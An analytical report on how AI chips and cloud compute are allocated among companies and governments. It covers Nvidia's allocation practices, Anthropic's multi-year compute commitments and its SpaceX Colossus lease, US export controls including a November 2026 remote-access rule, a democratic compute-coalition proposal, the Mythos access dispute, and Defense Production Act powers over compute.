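Nvidia has often sold chips at prices that left it with more orders than it could fill, and then decided which customers should wait. It could instead have raised prices until enough buyers dropped out. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has always closely watched how Nvidia divides its chips among cloud customers, according to The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia*. Huang told investors in 2024 that Nvidia tried to allocate fairly and avoid sending chips to customers whose data centres weren't ready. Requiring data centres to be ready favours companies that already have buildings and power.

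Nvidia also has a commercial reason to spread its chips around. Google and Amazon are among its largest customers, but they design chips that compete with Nvidia's. Smaller cloud companies have no chips of their own. Gardizy's *Why Nvidia Aids Cloud Rivals of AWS, Google and Microsoft* describes how Nvidia supports these smaller companies. In September 2025, for example, Nvidia agreed that until 2032 it would buy any capacity CoreWeave could not sell, in a deal initially worth $6.3 billion. This guarantee makes it easier for CoreWeave to borrow money and buy more Nvidia chips.

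The policy may be having some effect. Nvidia said its five largest customers brought in slightly over half of its data centre revenue in the quarter to January 2026, and that growth came mainly from its other customers.

Large customers still seem anxious to stay on good terms with Nvidia. Tom's Hardware covered a report that Amazon and Google tell Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, before they announce new chips of their own, because they don't want to surprise the supplier on whom much of their cloud business depends. The report relies on unnamed sources, and advance notice is weak evidence that Nvidia would punish anyone. But customers could worry about their place in the queue for chips even if Nvidia never threatened them.

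Cloud companies then decide who gets to use the chips they buy. In spring 2026, The Information's *Nvidia’s GPU Crunch Hits Microsoft, ChatGPT-5.5 Review, Meta’s AWS Chip Deal* discussed why Microsoft and other large providers were "hoarding" GPUs and leaving AI startups short. A startup may therefore fail to get chips even when Nvidia has shipped plenty to its cloud provider.

### Contracts that run for a decade

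A large developer secures capacity mainly by committing years in advance to pay for it. According to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report on a draft of the company's stock-market filing, Anthropic agreed to spend at least $111.1 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31.4 billion with Microsoft over seven to ten years, whether or not it used the capacity. If it spends less than it promised Google, it must pay the difference.

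These promises help get the data centres built. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by June had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. The owners of the future sites can borrow because Anthropic has promised to pay rent. An AI developer with good credit can therefore decide where new chips go without buying any, while a university or small company that can't make such a promise has to take what is left.

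Anthropic's commitments of every kind had reached $895.4 billion by the end of September (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Some of that capacity may never arrive, because about $213.8 billion of the total can be terminated or depends on conditions such as the supplier finding finance, premises or regulatory approval (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*). One $34.9 billion agreement ends if the cloud company Lambda fails to secure the lease on its building.

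Google, Amazon and Microsoft all invest in Anthropic, sell it compute, buy its models and develop competing models. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs". They may also learn about Anthropic's plans from its orders. Anthropic has responded by spreading its work across several suppliers and types of chip, using software that took years to develop. It is also leasing chips in dedicated data centres that outside partners will run, an arrangement it calls Anthropic Direct. Anthropic still won't own these chips, so the main change is that it will lease them from companies that don't compete with it.

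Short-term rentals are only part of the market, but their prices show how scarce chips are. Renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 in 2024, according to Epoch AI. The price fell to $1.70 by October 2025, then scarcity pushed it back up to $2.35 by March 2026.

### Colossus 1: renting to a rival

In 2026, SpaceX rented a large part of its AI compute to a competitor, Anthropic. On May 6, Anthropic announced that it would take all of Colossus 1, the data centre that xAI built quickly in a disused Memphis factory. The site has over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and more than 300 megawatts of power. Its compute is about 300,000 H100e, equal to nearly half of what xAI was using at the end of 2025.

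SpaceX had less use for Colossus 1 than its size suggests. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that slow connections and mismatched chips made it hard to link the site to SpaceX's other data centres. SpaceX was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2, a larger data centre it was building. The filing quoted by Willison (2026) describes using some compute for SpaceX's own AI while renting out "select compute capacity". SpaceX was also about to go public, and the lease gave it a large new source of income.

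The price was $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in all, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By June the deal covered about 325,000 GPUs, including some at Colossus 2. If the extra 105,000 were Nvidia GB200s, which count as 2.53 H100e each, the rent works out as follows:

300,000 + 105,000 × 2.53 ≈ 566,000 H100e

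$1.25 billion ÷ (566,000 × 730 hours) ≈ $3.03 per H100e-hour

That would be about 30 percent above the March price of $2.35 for a one-year H100 contract. Anthropic probably paid more because it needed a very large amount of compute immediately. SpaceX, a rival, phased in the capacity during May and June, far sooner than a new data centre would have been available.

Musk described the first version of the deal as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice of termination on either side, and wrote that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's". *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what the two companies later told regulators. In June, SpaceX assured the Securities and Exchange Commission that it did not depend on Anthropic, because it could easily find other customers for the chips or use them for its own models.

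By October both companies had deepened their commitments. Anthropic had agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion over terms extending into 2029. Its payments would reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. Neither side can give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. After that, either can leave with 90 days' notice.

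*SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX now makes more than half its money by renting compute to the two companies. Musk has sidelined some internal projects, including the image generator Grok Imagine, told engineers they could lose their jobs for wasting GPUs, and warned that renting out chips might pay better than developing AI. These rentals suggest that in ordinary commercial conditions, chips tend to go to whoever can earn the most with them, even a direct competitor. But the best-known example involves a site that didn't suit its owner, so it is weaker evidence about whether SpaceX or Google would rent out the chips they most wanted for themselves.

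### Shortage now, and perhaps a glut later

Google owns more AI compute than any other company, yet it pays SpaceX $920 million a month to rent more. Musk said in late November that Google wanted to rent still more (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*). He has an interest in saying so, but Google's payments are hard to explain unless it is short of suitable chips.

Anthropic's accounts also show what a shortage costs. In the third quarter, the company bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, about half of its total spending on compute and infrastructure, and said it cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. Compute costs rose to 58 cents per dollar of revenue, from 48 cents in the previous quarter, and helped turn an operating profit into a $567 million loss. Anthropic did not name the supplier, but SpaceX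 received about $5.0 billion that quarter from its largest customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic.

The evidence for a glut concerns what may happen when today's orders arrive. Anthropic has committed to pay for compute for years to come, but many of its customers can cut their use with little or no notice. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that customers had, as of June, contracted for about $10.8 billion of future services, while Anthropic had committed at least $475 billion to cloud companies. Anthropic expects to pay $69.8 billion under its commitments in the year after September, slightly more than the $68 billion in revenue it would make in a year if every quarter matched the third, at $17.0 billion.

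Anthropic can probably manage that for now. Its revenue grew by nearly half in the third quarter, and Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion. But it added less revenue in that quarter than in the one before, and the payments keep rising. If its growth slowed sharply, it could have more chips than its customers needed. The same could happen to any other developer that ordered chips with similar expectations.

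Smaller cloud companies could get into financial trouble first. In October, Musk wrote that lenders had "almost entirely shut off" money to companies without much revenue outside AI data centres, and predicted that many of the more than 200 specialised AI clouds would fail or merge. Musk isn't neutral, because these companies compete with SpaceX for tenants. Anthropic's amended filing is more reliable evidence for part of his claim. In it, Anthropic warns that financing problems at its suppliers could delay or reduce the capacity it has ordered.

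A shortage in 2026 could be followed by a glut in 2027 or 2028, because companies order capacity long before they know what demand will be. In a glut, owners would keep chips running even at rents far below today's, because electricity costs so little compared with the rent. If a takeoff began at that point, developers could rent idle compute quickly and cheaply. But a glut would also discourage new orders, and the chips of bankrupt cloud companies would probably pass to lenders or larger rivals. A takeoff a few years later might then start with fewer chips, owned by fewer companies, than if there had been no glut.

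### Would an owner honour a rival's lease in a takeoff?

No lease of AI chips has been through anything like a takeoff, so we can only guess how one would hold up. But the known terms of Anthropic's contracts show which suppliers would have to break an agreement to take their chips back and which would only have to wait for it to end.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Term | Known exit terms |
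|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $111.1 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic must pay for any shortfall in its spending |
| Amazon | $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Similar to Google's |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Non-cancelable unless Microsoft commits a serious breach and fails to remedy it |
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion in equipment leases | Several years | Neither side can cancel, except after a default |
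| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

The agreements with SpaceX look the least secure. Once all the chips were delivered, Anthropic would pay $9.3 billion a quarter for them, nearly as much as it spent on all compute in the third quarter of 2026. If a three-month takeoff began in mid-2027 and SpaceX gave notice on the first day, Anthropic would keep the chips until about the end of the takeoff. If the takeoff lasted a year, the same notice would let SpaceX have them back for the last nine months without breaking the agreements. SpaceX might also threaten to give notice just to raise the rent.

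An owner's choice depends on what the chips are worth to each side. Suppose a tenant with an excellent model pays $2.74 an hour for a chip and earns $8 an hour from it. The owner has a weaker model and could earn $6, so it would gain $3.26 an hour by taking the chip back, before paying any damages. But both would be better off if the owner instead offered the tenant a new lease at $7. If money were all that mattered, the tenant with the better model would probably keep the chips but lose much of its profit to higher rent.

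In a takeoff, the owner might also care who wins. If it would pay more than $2 an hour per chip to stop the tenant from pulling ahead, no rent the tenant could afford would be enough to secure the chips. SpaceX, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all develop AI, so any of them could come to see a tenant as a rival. Broadcom makes chips but has no frontier model of its own, so it has much less reason to.

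The usual penalties for breaking a contract might not deter an owner that thought the stakes were high enough. Courts can take years to award damages, and cloud contracts commonly cap them. A tenant could ask a judge for an urgent order to keep the chips running, but even a few weeks without them would matter in a takeoff lasting months. An owner would also care less about its reputation for reliability if it expected the next six months to determine its future.

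Compute owners still have strong reasons to honour their leases. Google and Amazon own part of Anthropic and would share in its gains. A cloud company that evicted one tenant would frighten the others, including banks, hospitals and governments outside the AI race. SpaceX would have to replace a third or more of its revenue if it broke its leases. Owners that borrowed against a tenant's rent could default if they stopped collecting it. Nobody would know at the time that a takeoff had begun, so an executive would have to decide whether to break a contract worth over $100 billion after a few months of unusually fast progress that might not continue.

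An owner could also restrict a tenant's compute without cutting off chips already in use. It could deliver new capacity late and blame a shortage of parts, give its own lab the newest chips, or refuse to extend a lease. Anthropic warns investors in its filing that suppliers might curtail or reprice its compute as well as terminate it. Companies often list far more risks in such documents than they expect to face, so the warning isn't evidence that any supplier plans to do this. But if an owner did turn against a tenant, these methods seem more likely than cutting off running chips, because the tenant would struggle to prove what had happened in time to do anything about it.

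Companies that own both chips and a frontier lab would have a further advantage, because they could move compute between their own departments without an outside party's agreement. Google had roughly four million H100e operating at the end of 2025, and DeepMind used about 1.6 million of them. Some of the rest ran advertising and search systems, which Google could scale back at a cost to its revenue. It could therefore give DeepMind considerably more compute within weeks and still honour every lease. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable reserve. They could move chips from serving customers to research, but they would lose income when they needed it to bid for more compute.

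## How do governments already influence who gets compute?

Companies allocate most chips through contracts, and governments determine which of those contracts are legal. The United States has the most influence, because most leading AI chips are American designs and nearly all depend on American technology. Its main tool is export controls, which stop companies from sending certain goods abroad without a licence. The government can also affect who gets chips without issuing an order, because suppliers tend to avoid customers who might get them into trouble with it.

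### How export controls divide up chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs US export controls on chips. Whether a chip needs a licence depends on how powerful it is, where it is going and who will use it. BIS can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. Its authority extends to chips made abroad with American technology, so TSMC needs permission to send an advanced AI chip from Taiwan to China even if the chip has never been in the United States.

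Since October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security has restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024), a package of corrections and clarifications, covers both. The chip controls limit what a country can install now, while the equipment controls limit what it can produce several years later.

While chips are scarce, export controls mostly change who gets them rather than how many are made. TSMC can package only so many AI chips a month, so a chip that Nvidia isn't allowed to sell to a Chinese company usually goes to someone else. American cloud companies have therefore probably gained from the controls, even if Nvidia has lost customers.

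The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) came closest to worldwide quotas in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have created a tiered licensing system for every country and added controls on the weights of some models. Under one quota, reproduced by CustomsMobile, which republishes US trade regulations, certain approved companies from the United States and close allies could have placed no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power outside that group of countries. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

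### First claim for American buyers

Later in 2025, some members of Congress tried to give American customers first claim on scarce chips. The GAIN AI Act would have required companies to certify, before exporting advanced chips to China or another "country of concern", that American customers had been able to buy them and were not still waiting for orders. Nvidia opposed the bill, saying that it never deprived American customers to serve others. Microsoft, which would have been among the first customers to get chips under the bill, supported it. The Senate included the measure in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final version that December.

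A month later, BIS adopted a weaker form of the same idea. President Trump had decided to let Nvidia sell its H200, an older but still powerful chip, to China. The resulting rule in the Federal Register (2026) caps shipments of any such chip to China and Macau at half the number shipped for use in the United States. An outside laboratory must check every shipment. The rule also requires that chips for China not take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users.

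The GAIN AI Act would have given American companies with unfilled orders grounds to object to an export, whereas the January rule gives individual buyers no such grounds. Neither would do much for a university or startup short of money, because even a buyer with the right to buy first has to pay the seller's price, which the hyperscalers can most easily afford.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

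Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally use chips they could not import by renting them in data centres abroad. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this gap with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect immediately, on November 19, while BIS was still collecting comments. The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence", following an executive order that changed the government's terminology.

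The rule sets conditions on the chips, not on the rental contract. Anyone who sends advanced chips to an overseas data centre needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to companies based in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. The operator also needs a licence if the data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive. BIS will judge applications case by case.

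Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing speed. An H100 counts as 15,832, so:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

The limit applies to a single data centre, or to several that an operator has linked to work as one. It seems to apply to all the Chinese customers at a site combined.

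A cluster of 758 H100s is very small by the standards of frontier developers. A training run the size of Grok 4's would need about 94 times as many chips running for nine months. But the final training run for DeepSeek's V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, which 758 H100s could provide in about five months. A Chinese company could therefore train a fairly capable model on rented chips without a licence, as long as it had few failed attempts and no competing customers at the same site.

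Better software would also weaken the limit, because the threshold measures only how much arithmetic the chips can do. If algorithms became 100,000 times as efficient, which is Tom Davidson's benchmark for a software intelligence explosion, 758 H100s could do as much as 76 million can today, which is more than all the world's current AI compute. A Chinese company would need the improved algorithms to benefit, but BIS would probably still have to revise the threshold repeatedly during a takeoff.

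A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS thinks chips are unusually likely to be diverted from these countries, and the Commerce Secretary can add other countries to the list. American companies and their subsidiaries are exempt if the exporter files reports.

| Where the chips are going | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
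| A Chinese company's own data centre in any country | Yes, as before November |
| A Japanese cloud company that rents 5,000 H100s to a Chinese AI developer | Yes |
| The same company, if it rents out only 500 to Chinese customers | No |
| The same company, if it runs a Chinese retailer's recommendation system on 5,000 | No |
| A Malaysian cloud company with no Chinese customers | Yes |
| An American company's data centre in Malaysia with no Chinese customers | No, but the exporter must report it |

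The last two rows show that the rule also favours some companies over others within the same country. A Malaysian cloud company must wait for a licence that a competing American hyperscaler doesn't need. Unless BIS approves licences quickly, more of the compute in these five countries will probably belong to American companies.

The exception for recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops and social media companies, could be hard to police. Operators can easily switch many chips from recommending videos to training a language model, so someone would have to check what the chips were doing.

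Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. Factories and packaging companies must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data centre chip, and they now have fewer ways to show otherwise when the designer is from a country that needs a licence. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

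### Nvidia's November

According to Steele (2026), in *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid mounting scandals*, the rule came out during a scandal at Nvidia. On October 29, the New York Times reportedly published a story saying that the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), a businesswoman who had worked for Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer. The newspaper also reportedly said that China's main spy agency had recruited her to gather information on him while Megaspeed channelled AI chips to China.

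Huang admitted the affair on November 8 and apologised. Nvidia's board hired outside lawyers to investigate, but said it had "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised national security or company secrets. On November 11, the New York Times reported another affair, with an executive he directly managed. Huang resigned the next day with immediate effect, and Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive, according to PBS News' *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO* (2026).

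The espionage allegation is unproven. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in wake of affair* (2026) reports that US intelligence agencies suspect Alice Huang of spying, and that President Trump said the FBI was investigating her romantic and business ties to Jensen Huang. The Associated Press could not independently confirm the New York Times' reports, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Affair Scandal With Alleged Chinese Spy* (2026). Megaspeed said it took its duty to comply with export controls "extremely seriously".

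BIS announced its rule on November 15, three days after the resignation. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to the scandal, but the government had been working on such a rule for some time. Before the rule's release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that officials were completing it and that it could help the department answer its critics. The scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content, since officials could hardly have written changes to ten parts of the export regulations from scratch in the 17 days after the first story.

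The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), unusually credits the Treasury and the National Security Council, rather than BIS, with writing the rule. This suggests that the White House had taken the decision away from the agency normally responsible.

### Suppliers went further than the law

Nvidia had already begun to limit rentals to Chinese companies. On November 3, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was telling data centre partners to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese companies (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*). Five people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Nvidia gave the instruction orally and that its sales and regional teams monitored compliance (InternetUA, 2026, *Nvidia зобов'язала дата-центри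 продавати щонайменше 51% послуг не китайським клієнтам*). The instruction applied worldwide, but only to future contracts.

Nvidia did not confirm the limit in its published reply. The company said American policy had long encouraged cloud companies to use American infrastructure and attract customers in any region.

Under Nvidia's reported limit, a cloud company with 100,000 H100s could have rented 49,000 of them to Chinese customers, about 65 times as many as BIS now allows at one site without a licence.

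Chinese companies expected tighter restrictions. The Business Times' *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (2026), based on three unnamed sources, reports that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed securing Nvidia capacity abroad and that other companies had contacted data centre operators. Smaller AI developers were considering approaching providers in South-east Asia. Booking early probably helped them little, because the rule gave existing arrangements only 90 days.

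Some chip sellers then went further than the government. A week after the rule took effect, they were reportedly refusing to supply neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI chips) if any of their capacity went to Chinese companies (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, citing CNBC). The rule still allowed small rentals, recommendation systems and anything BIS licensed. But a seller can't easily monitor what a distant data centre does with its chips, and in a shortage it can find another buyer who poses no legal risk.

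In a fast takeoff, this could make export controls work sooner than their formal deadlines suggest. The sellers acted within about a week, whereas a three-month takeoff could be nearly over before the 90-day grace period ended. But sellers could refuse only new chips, and the data centres that already had chips would decide whether to cut off existing customers.

### Do the controls work?

BIS justifies the rule by citing the military and intelligence uses of AI, including weapons design, cyber-espionage and disinformation. In a takeoff, the United States would also want to limit how many AI workers a rival could run.

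Chinese companies' behaviour suggests that the controls hold them back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports that the black-market price of racks of Nvidia's B300 chips had climbed to $2.8 million. Companies would hardly pay that much, or move their work to data centres abroad, if they could easily get equally good chips at home. The price alone is weaker evidence, because AI chips have become more expensive everywhere.

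However, Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with an earlier version of the export controls. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, argued in May 2025 that the policy had failed, because Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent while local competitors improved. Huang had an obvious commercial interest, and the fall in Nvidia's share doesn't show that the controls failed to limit China's compute, since Chinese companies may have switched to chips that were slower or harder to get.

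The export controls have probably slowed China's growth in compute substantially, but much less than an effective ban would have. We cannot measure their effect directly because nobody knows how much compute China would have had without them.

The case for restricting rentals is less clear than the case for restricting sales. Renters are easier to cut off than owners, and the United States could pressure an operator in Malaysia but not one in Shanghai. If the United States restricts rentals now, it may push Chinese companies towards smuggled and Chinese-made chips and lose that leverage.

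But a company that trains a model on rented chips can copy the weights to its own computers before anyone cuts off its access. Renting therefore leaves the United States with much more leverage over inference than over training. A policy based on this difference would restrict large training runs and allow more inference. The threshold does this only roughly, because a company can spread inference across many unconnected data centres more easily than a large training run.

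### A compute coalition of democracies

Governments use export controls to try to keep compute away from rivals. They can also try to attract more of it to themselves and their allies. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes that democracies cooperate to do this and keep most new data centres out of authoritarian countries. The aim is to increase democracies' share of construction, not to speed it up overall. The paper reports that in 2025 the United States hosted about 75 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute, while the European Union had less than 5 percent.

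To find out what governments could do, they built a financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. In the United States such a site is worth about $10 billion over its life. Each change below would reduce that value:

| Change | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | About $550 million |
| Doubling of electricity prices | $441 million |
| Loss of typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
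| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

Delay costs so much mainly because a site of this size could earn nearly $200 million a month. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that it takes about 22 months to get a large data centre running in the United Arab Emirates and 24 in the United States, but 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. A one-year delay would drop the United States from second to fifth in their ranking. They stress that their model rests on many contestable assumptions and that its trends are more reliable than any single figure.

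They therefore advise governments to shorten waits for permits and grid connections instead of subsidising a profitable industry. A government could offer faster approval to developers that use clean energy, invest in the grid or make tax commitments. Members of the coalition would fast-track one another's investments and jointly develop weak parts of the supply chain, such as critical minerals. They would also share AI safety research and agree on common standards for reporting incidents.

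The proposal would affect where compute is located more than who uses it. If Amazon built a data centre in Germany and rented it to Anthropic, Germany could tax and inspect the site, but German researchers would gain no right to use it. A government could ask for reserved capacity for its researchers in return for faster approval, since the model implies that saving a year is worth hundreds of millions of dollars to the developer. The proposal would also have little effect on a takeoff in the next two years, because even the fastest countries need nearly that long to build a large site.

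The coalition would also have to deal with the fact that the top-ranked country, the United Arab Emirates, is a monarchy. Another difficulty is that five months after the paper came out, the United States put Brazil and Indonesia, two of the world's largest democracies, on its list of countries that need a licence for advanced chips. Governments may hesitate to rely on American chips if the United States can suddenly change their access.

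### The Mythos dispute

In spring 2026, the White House tried to influence how Anthropic, an American company, shared its AI model Mythos among users. Anthropic had announced Mythos in early April. The model could find and exploit software flaws without human help, and in testing it discovered thousands of previously unknown ones. Anthropic thought it too dangerous for general release, so it let about 50 organisations use it on their own systems through a programme called Project Glasswing. They included operators of critical infrastructure and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency.

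Anthropic then planned to add about 70 organisations, for a total of roughly 120. At the end of April, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had told the company it opposed the plan. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* describes two objections. Officials feared that more users would mean more opportunities for misuse, a concern that had grown after unauthorised users got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. They also doubted that Anthropic had enough compute to serve 120 organisations without degrading the model's performance for the government.

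The second objection relied on officials' view of Anthropic's capacity. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that the president's AI adviser, David Sacks, and others believed Anthropic had less compute than its competitors and that its new deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom would take time to help. Anthropic disagreed. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* quotes a spokesperson saying that "compute is not a constraint" and that the company was discussing with the government how to bring in additional parties.

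Both sides may have been partly right. Within days, Anthropic announced its deal for Colossus 1, which added compute equal to about a quarter of what it had been using at the end of 2025. A company with plenty of compute would not have needed so much so quickly. But Anthropic could have guaranteed good service to 120 organisations by giving them priority over its ordinary customers, so its total compute mattered less than how it divided it.

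In early May the dispute was still unresolved. Anthropic was negotiating over new participants instead of simply adding them, and the White House was considering an executive action on the government's use of advanced AI but had no final draft. The Next Web describes Anthropic as "blocked", though none of these accounts mentions a formal order.

This was at most a partial case of the government allocating compute. Officials wanted to limit other users partly to protect the government's own access, which is a form of rationing, but they were rationing access to one model rather than chips. If Anthropic had turned the 70 organisations away, it could have used the spare chips for ordinary customers, and nothing in the reports suggests that it would have had to reserve them for the NSA. The security objection might also have led to the same result even with unlimited compute. The episode is therefore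 better evidence that the government can informally obstruct a use of compute than that it can direct compute to a use it prefers.

The White House's influence depended partly on what Anthropic wanted from it. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after talks broke down over using its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. By late April, the White House was looking for a way to let agencies use Anthropic's models anyway, so the company had a strong reason not to defy it. A developer that wanted nothing from the government could have ignored the objection until officials used their powers to compel it.

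Informal pressure is fast, since an official can object to a plan the day they hear of it, but it leaves the people it affects with little protection. An organisation that Anthropic had planned to add would have had no order to challenge in court, and might never have learned that it was still waiting partly because the government needed the model itself.

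## Could a government take over compute in an emergency?

Informal pressure of the kind the White House put on Anthropic over Mythos works best on a company that wants something from the government. In an emergency, officials might prefer to give orders. The broadest American law for this is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Officials could use it to have government orders for chips and cloud services filled ahead of other customers' within a few weeks. It is much less clear that they could take compute from one company and give it to another. The Act will expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it.

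### Five powers

Title I of the US Defense Production Act lets the government make companies accept its orders and fill them before others, and lets it allocate materials, services and facilities. Title III lets it buy goods or pay to expand their supply, and Title VII lets it demand information.

| Power | Chipmaker | Cloud company | Frontier developer | What the president must find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
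| Priority | Ships the government's chips first | Runs the government's jobs first | Answers the government's requests first | The order promotes national defence |
| Compelled contracts | Must accept an order for chips it makes | Must accept the government as a customer | Must sell access to an existing model; whether it must build a new one is disputed | The company is capable of the work |
| Allocation | Reserves chips, or stops selling to some buyers | Reserves capacity, or limits how much goes to one use | Could gain or lose compute, and perhaps control over its terms of service | Two further findings if the order controls a civilian market |
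| Purchases (Title III) | Sells chips, or gets money for a factory | Sells capacity | Sells services | Three findings, which the president can often waive |
| Information (Title VII) | Reports output and customers | Reports who rents its chips | Reports training runs and safety tests | The government needs the information to carry out the Act |

Under the Defense Production Act, "national defense" covers more than the armed forces. Congress widened the term in 2003 to include protecting critical infrastructure, and the Act counts computer systems as infrastructure (Dodge 2024, *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act*). An administration would probably have little trouble arguing that AI chips qualify.

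### How a rated order works

A rated order is one that a supplier must fill ahead of its ordinary business. These orders are routine. The Defense Department places about 300,000 a year, according to *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. The two ranks are DO orders, which go ahead of all unrated orders, and DX orders, which go ahead of DO orders as well.

The Department of Commerce's *Processing Defense Priorities and Allocation System (DPAS) Rated Orders* (2025) explains the process for companies. A supplier has 10 working days to accept or reject a DX order in writing, and 15 for a DO order. If it can't deliver by the requested date, it must offer the earliest date it can meet, and it can't use its commitments to ordinary customers as an excuse. It must reschedule those customers' orders if necessary and pass the rating on to its own American suppliers, who must also put the order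 first.

Waiting two or three weeks just for an answer to an order would be a serious delay in a three-month takeoff. But the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) lets officials demand an answer to urgent disaster-response orders in as little as six hours, or twelve if the disaster is imminent. To use these deadlines, officials would have to present the takeoff as that kind of emergency, which would be easier after an AI-enabled attack than after a few months of surprising progress.

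If the Pentagon sent Nvidia a rated order for chips totalling a million H100e, Nvidia could fill it with less than three weeks' output. This assumes that the world's stock grew from about 20 million to 50 million H100e over the past year and that Nvidia supplied two-thirds of the increase, or around 55,000 H100e a day. But the government would then need roughly a gigawatt of data centre capacity to run the chips, which few if any agencies have to spare.

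A rated order for cloud services avoids this problem because the chips are already running. The cloud company would have to put the government's work ahead of its unrated contracts, including leases held by frontier developers. Renting a million H100s for three months would cost about $5.1 billion at the March price of $2.35 per chip-hour. That is far more than the Act's fund usually holds, but agencies pay for rated orders from their ordinary budgets, and the Pentagon's is around $1 trillion a year.

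The supplier's own staff would keep running the chips, so the government would also avoid the main difficulty of seizing a data centre by force. But the Act does not apply to employment contracts, so an engineer who objects can resign even though the company must fill the order.

A hyperscaler with its own frontier lab could fill a rated order by taking chips from a rival developer that leases them, while leaving its own lab's chips alone. Commerce's rules don't seem to specify which ordinary customer's order must be delayed, and they protect suppliers from claims by customers whose orders they delay to comply. The hyperscaler would therefore have a legal defence that it would lack if it simply broke the lease.

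### When a company can refuse

A company may reject a rated order on a few grounds, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. For example, it may refuse if it doesn't supply the item or service, or if the government won't meet the company's regular terms of sale.

*Summary of DPAS Requirements* (2025), from the American chip manufacturer SkyWater Technology, also lists, among the orders a company may refuse, those for items that it makes for its own use and has not sold for two years. Under the version of the rule published by FEMA, the federal disaster agency, a company that has sold some of these items in those two years must accept rated orders up to the quantity, or the share of its production, that it sold.

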